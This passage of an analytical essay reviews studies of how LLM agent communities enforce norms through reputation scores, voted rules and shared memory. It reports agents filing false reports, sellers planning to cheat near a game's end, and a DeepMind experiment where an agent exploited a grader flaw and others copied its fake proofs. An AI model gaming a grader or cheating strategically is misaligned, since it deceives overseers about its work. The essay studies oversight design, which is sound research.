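| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 5.07 | 1.36 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.87 | 6.83 |
| Plain reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 3.35 | 1.62 |
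| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 3.93 | 1.83 |

For fine-tuned marketers and chatbots, EscRepVote scored roughly twice as high as the simplest scheme, which fits the claim that it halved wrongful removals. It came first in four of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, and second in seven.

EscRepVote's clearest weakness is against agents ordered to file false reports. Removing false reporters worked much better against them (6.83 versus 1.83 for chatbots), because EscRepVote never removes an agent for lying. A liar loses influence but stays until the platform upholds somebody's report against it. With fine-tuned chatbots, however, removing false reporters did worse than chance. Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote to an operator who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect, which seems right.

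The ranking of the better schemes is uncertain. In a smaller set of runs, Ye and Steinhardt replaced the 3 in the penalty with 1, 5 or 7. For chatbots told to win at all costs, the scores for 1, 3, 5 and 7 were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64. Ye and Steinhardt attribute swings like these to chance.

The simplest scheme may also look worse than it is because it removes some agents before they have had much chance to break a norm. An agent counts as a violator only if it broke a norm during the run, so these agents count as compliant.

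### A record that no agent has to remember

An agent's false report drops out of its context after five rounds, but the platform's record of it lasts, so a lie in round 2 still reduces the agent's influence in round 15. The platform stores the record as a few numbers per agent and updates them by arithmetic. No model has to summarise, rewrite or search for the record, so it avoids most of the ways a private note can fail. However, a model checks the reports, and its mistakes stay in the record.

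The agents learn very little from this record. A removed agent has no later rounds in which to behave better, and the remaining agents see who was removed but not why. Nobody tells them whether their reports passed the check or what their reliability is, so they can hardly learn to report honestly from a penalty they can't see. The norms were also in the prompt in every round, so the study tests how well a community can enforce norms, not whether its members can learn them.

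*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a way for agents to manage a shared knowledge base. Johnson argues that an agent without lasting memory may not know it has been sanctioned, so the system has to enforce the sanction itself, for example by limiting how often the agent may contribute. Johnson would also let agents look up the rules and their own standing. An assistant with fixed weights could then start each session knowing that it was on a warning. Johnson's simulation didn't test these sanctions.

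A fuller record could also help agents learn. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a simulated market with a public file of rules and a permanent log that links every sanction to the rule behind it. Agents receive notices drawn from the log. A notice that identifies the broken rule would spare an agent most of the inference that the newcomer in the debates failed to make.

Agents that know how the record works can also plan their cheating around it. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), every seller in a market that relied on reputation planned to cheat near the end of the game, when a good reputation would soon be worthless, even though nobody had instructed them to.

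### Norms that agents vote on

A community can also keep the norm itself in a shared record. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had ten agents fish a simulated lake without telling them how their effort would affect the stock. In each round, every agent chose how hard to fish, could fine another agent, proposed a rule for the village and voted on the proposals. The harness copied the winning rule word for word into every agent's prompt for the next round, next to a personal strategy that the agent kept updating. Some agents started with an altruistic strategy, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one.

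A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed. To see what kept villages going, Gupta and colleagues removed the voting, the information about how well other agents were doing, or both, in tests of three models. Villages lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither, 17.6 with only the information about others, and 27.1 with only the voting. The reported averages imply about 23 rounds with both, so watching successful neighbours may have undone some of the benefit of a common rule. Voting didn't help every model, as villages of GPT-4o agents lasted 16.7 rounds with voting alone, while those of the other two models averaged 32.3.

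Gupta and colleagues also ran simulations with simple rule-based agents, which copied the strategies of richer neighbours directly. They report that the language models' behaviour was "stickier to the initial norm", because the language-model agents changed only through what they read in their prompts. In the rule-based simulations, villages that mixed altruistic and selfish agents were the most successful in a fast-growing lake, but this was not consistently true with language models. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to this stickiness.

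They didn't measure stickiness directly, and some of their results are evidence against it. In the fast-growing lake, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in how long villages lasted, and the mix of starting strategies accounted for only 2%. Villages of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 agents typically lasted about 30 rounds whatever strategies they started with. The models' tendencies seem to have mattered more than the first text they were given, as the theory of appropriateness would predict for norms stored in the weights.

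The sample rules sometimes persisted and sometimes changed. In one DeepSeek-R1 village, agents proposed the same rule, word for word, in rounds 10 and 20. It limited everyone's effort to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. By round 50, the rule also included penalties, payments to poorer villagers and an instruction to prioritize agents 0 and 5. In a GPT-4o village, the recommended effort fell from 1.0 to 0.6 over 30 rounds, even though the paper describes that model's targets as essentially unchanged.

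A voted rule would suit a newcomer with fixed weights, because the newcomer could read an arbitrary norm instead of guessing it. Someone still has to maintain the text, however. The rule giving priority to agents 0 and 5 was presumably an emergency measure, but a newcomer that read it later could not know that.

### What one error costs

Suppose a company runs 50 assistants, and each has a 10% chance of drawing the wrong lesson from any rebuke it interprets (invented figures). If each assistant receives its own rebuke and keeps private notes, about five will learn the wrong lesson. If they share a memory store, one rebuke can teach them all, but there is a 10% chance that all 50 will learn the wrong lesson. The average number of mistaken assistants is the same in both cases, but five that behave unlike the other 45 will probably attract attention, while 50 that make the same mistake can look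 as though they are following a custom.

Claude Tag reads the same workspace notes in every channel, so those notes are already a shared record of this kind. Agents that keep only private notes avoid the risk of all picking up the same error, but they can't use those notes to share information. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents that needed a value from a partner never succeeded once each had a private store, although they kept looking for the value in their own stores.

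An error in a shared store can spread quickly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, recounts a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems and every accepted solution went into a common library. After the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. That agent's fake proof entered the library, others copied the trick, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted fake proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

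The agents' instructions prohibited cheating and warned that the organisers would reject any attempt. Some agents saw fake proofs enter the library and concluded that the warning was a bluff. In effect, the lack of sanctions taught them that the stated norm wasn't in force. About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and tried to report the problem, but they couldn't dispute or remove an entry, and nobody was monitoring the complaints channel.

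A shared record therefore needs a way for members to challenge it. In Johnson's proposal, trusted agents can dispute an entry, and reviewers who had no part in accepting it then decide whether it stays. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves unresolved conflicts to a person or an agreed procedure. Usually only the agent and its administrator can correct a private note, and they may never learn that it is wrong.

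Pooling many opinions limits the damage any one can do, as long as most are honest. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built a system in which agents rate tools, data sources and one another from 0 to 1. The worst possible rating lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. In their simulations, slander did little harm until the slanderers approached half of the raters, at which point the system classed nearly all honest agents as untrustworthy.

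Half of the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's populations were bad from the start, yet EscRepVote still did better than chance. This is probably because a model compared each report with the target's actions, so the outcome didn't depend only on members' claims. An office could similarly check a complaint against the messages in the channel, but only if it has a written norm to judge them by. If half of the members honestly disagree about what is acceptable, there may be no shared norm to record.

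Old errors should also count for less over time. In the system that Chard and colleagues built, a rating loses half its weight every three days, whereas EscRepVote's counts never shrink. A three-day half-life would be far too short for a norm that seldom applies, but if records are permanent and agents can be removed, a wrongly sanctioned agent cannot clear its record through good conduct. Chard and colleagues saw a related problem when agents avoided everyone with a low score, because the system then received no new evidence about the avoided agents.

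Ye and Steinhardt suggest testing milder penalties, such as temporary suspension, which would reduce the harm from a mistaken report. A suspended agent would also return to the group, and it could apply the lesson if the platform told it which norm it had broken.
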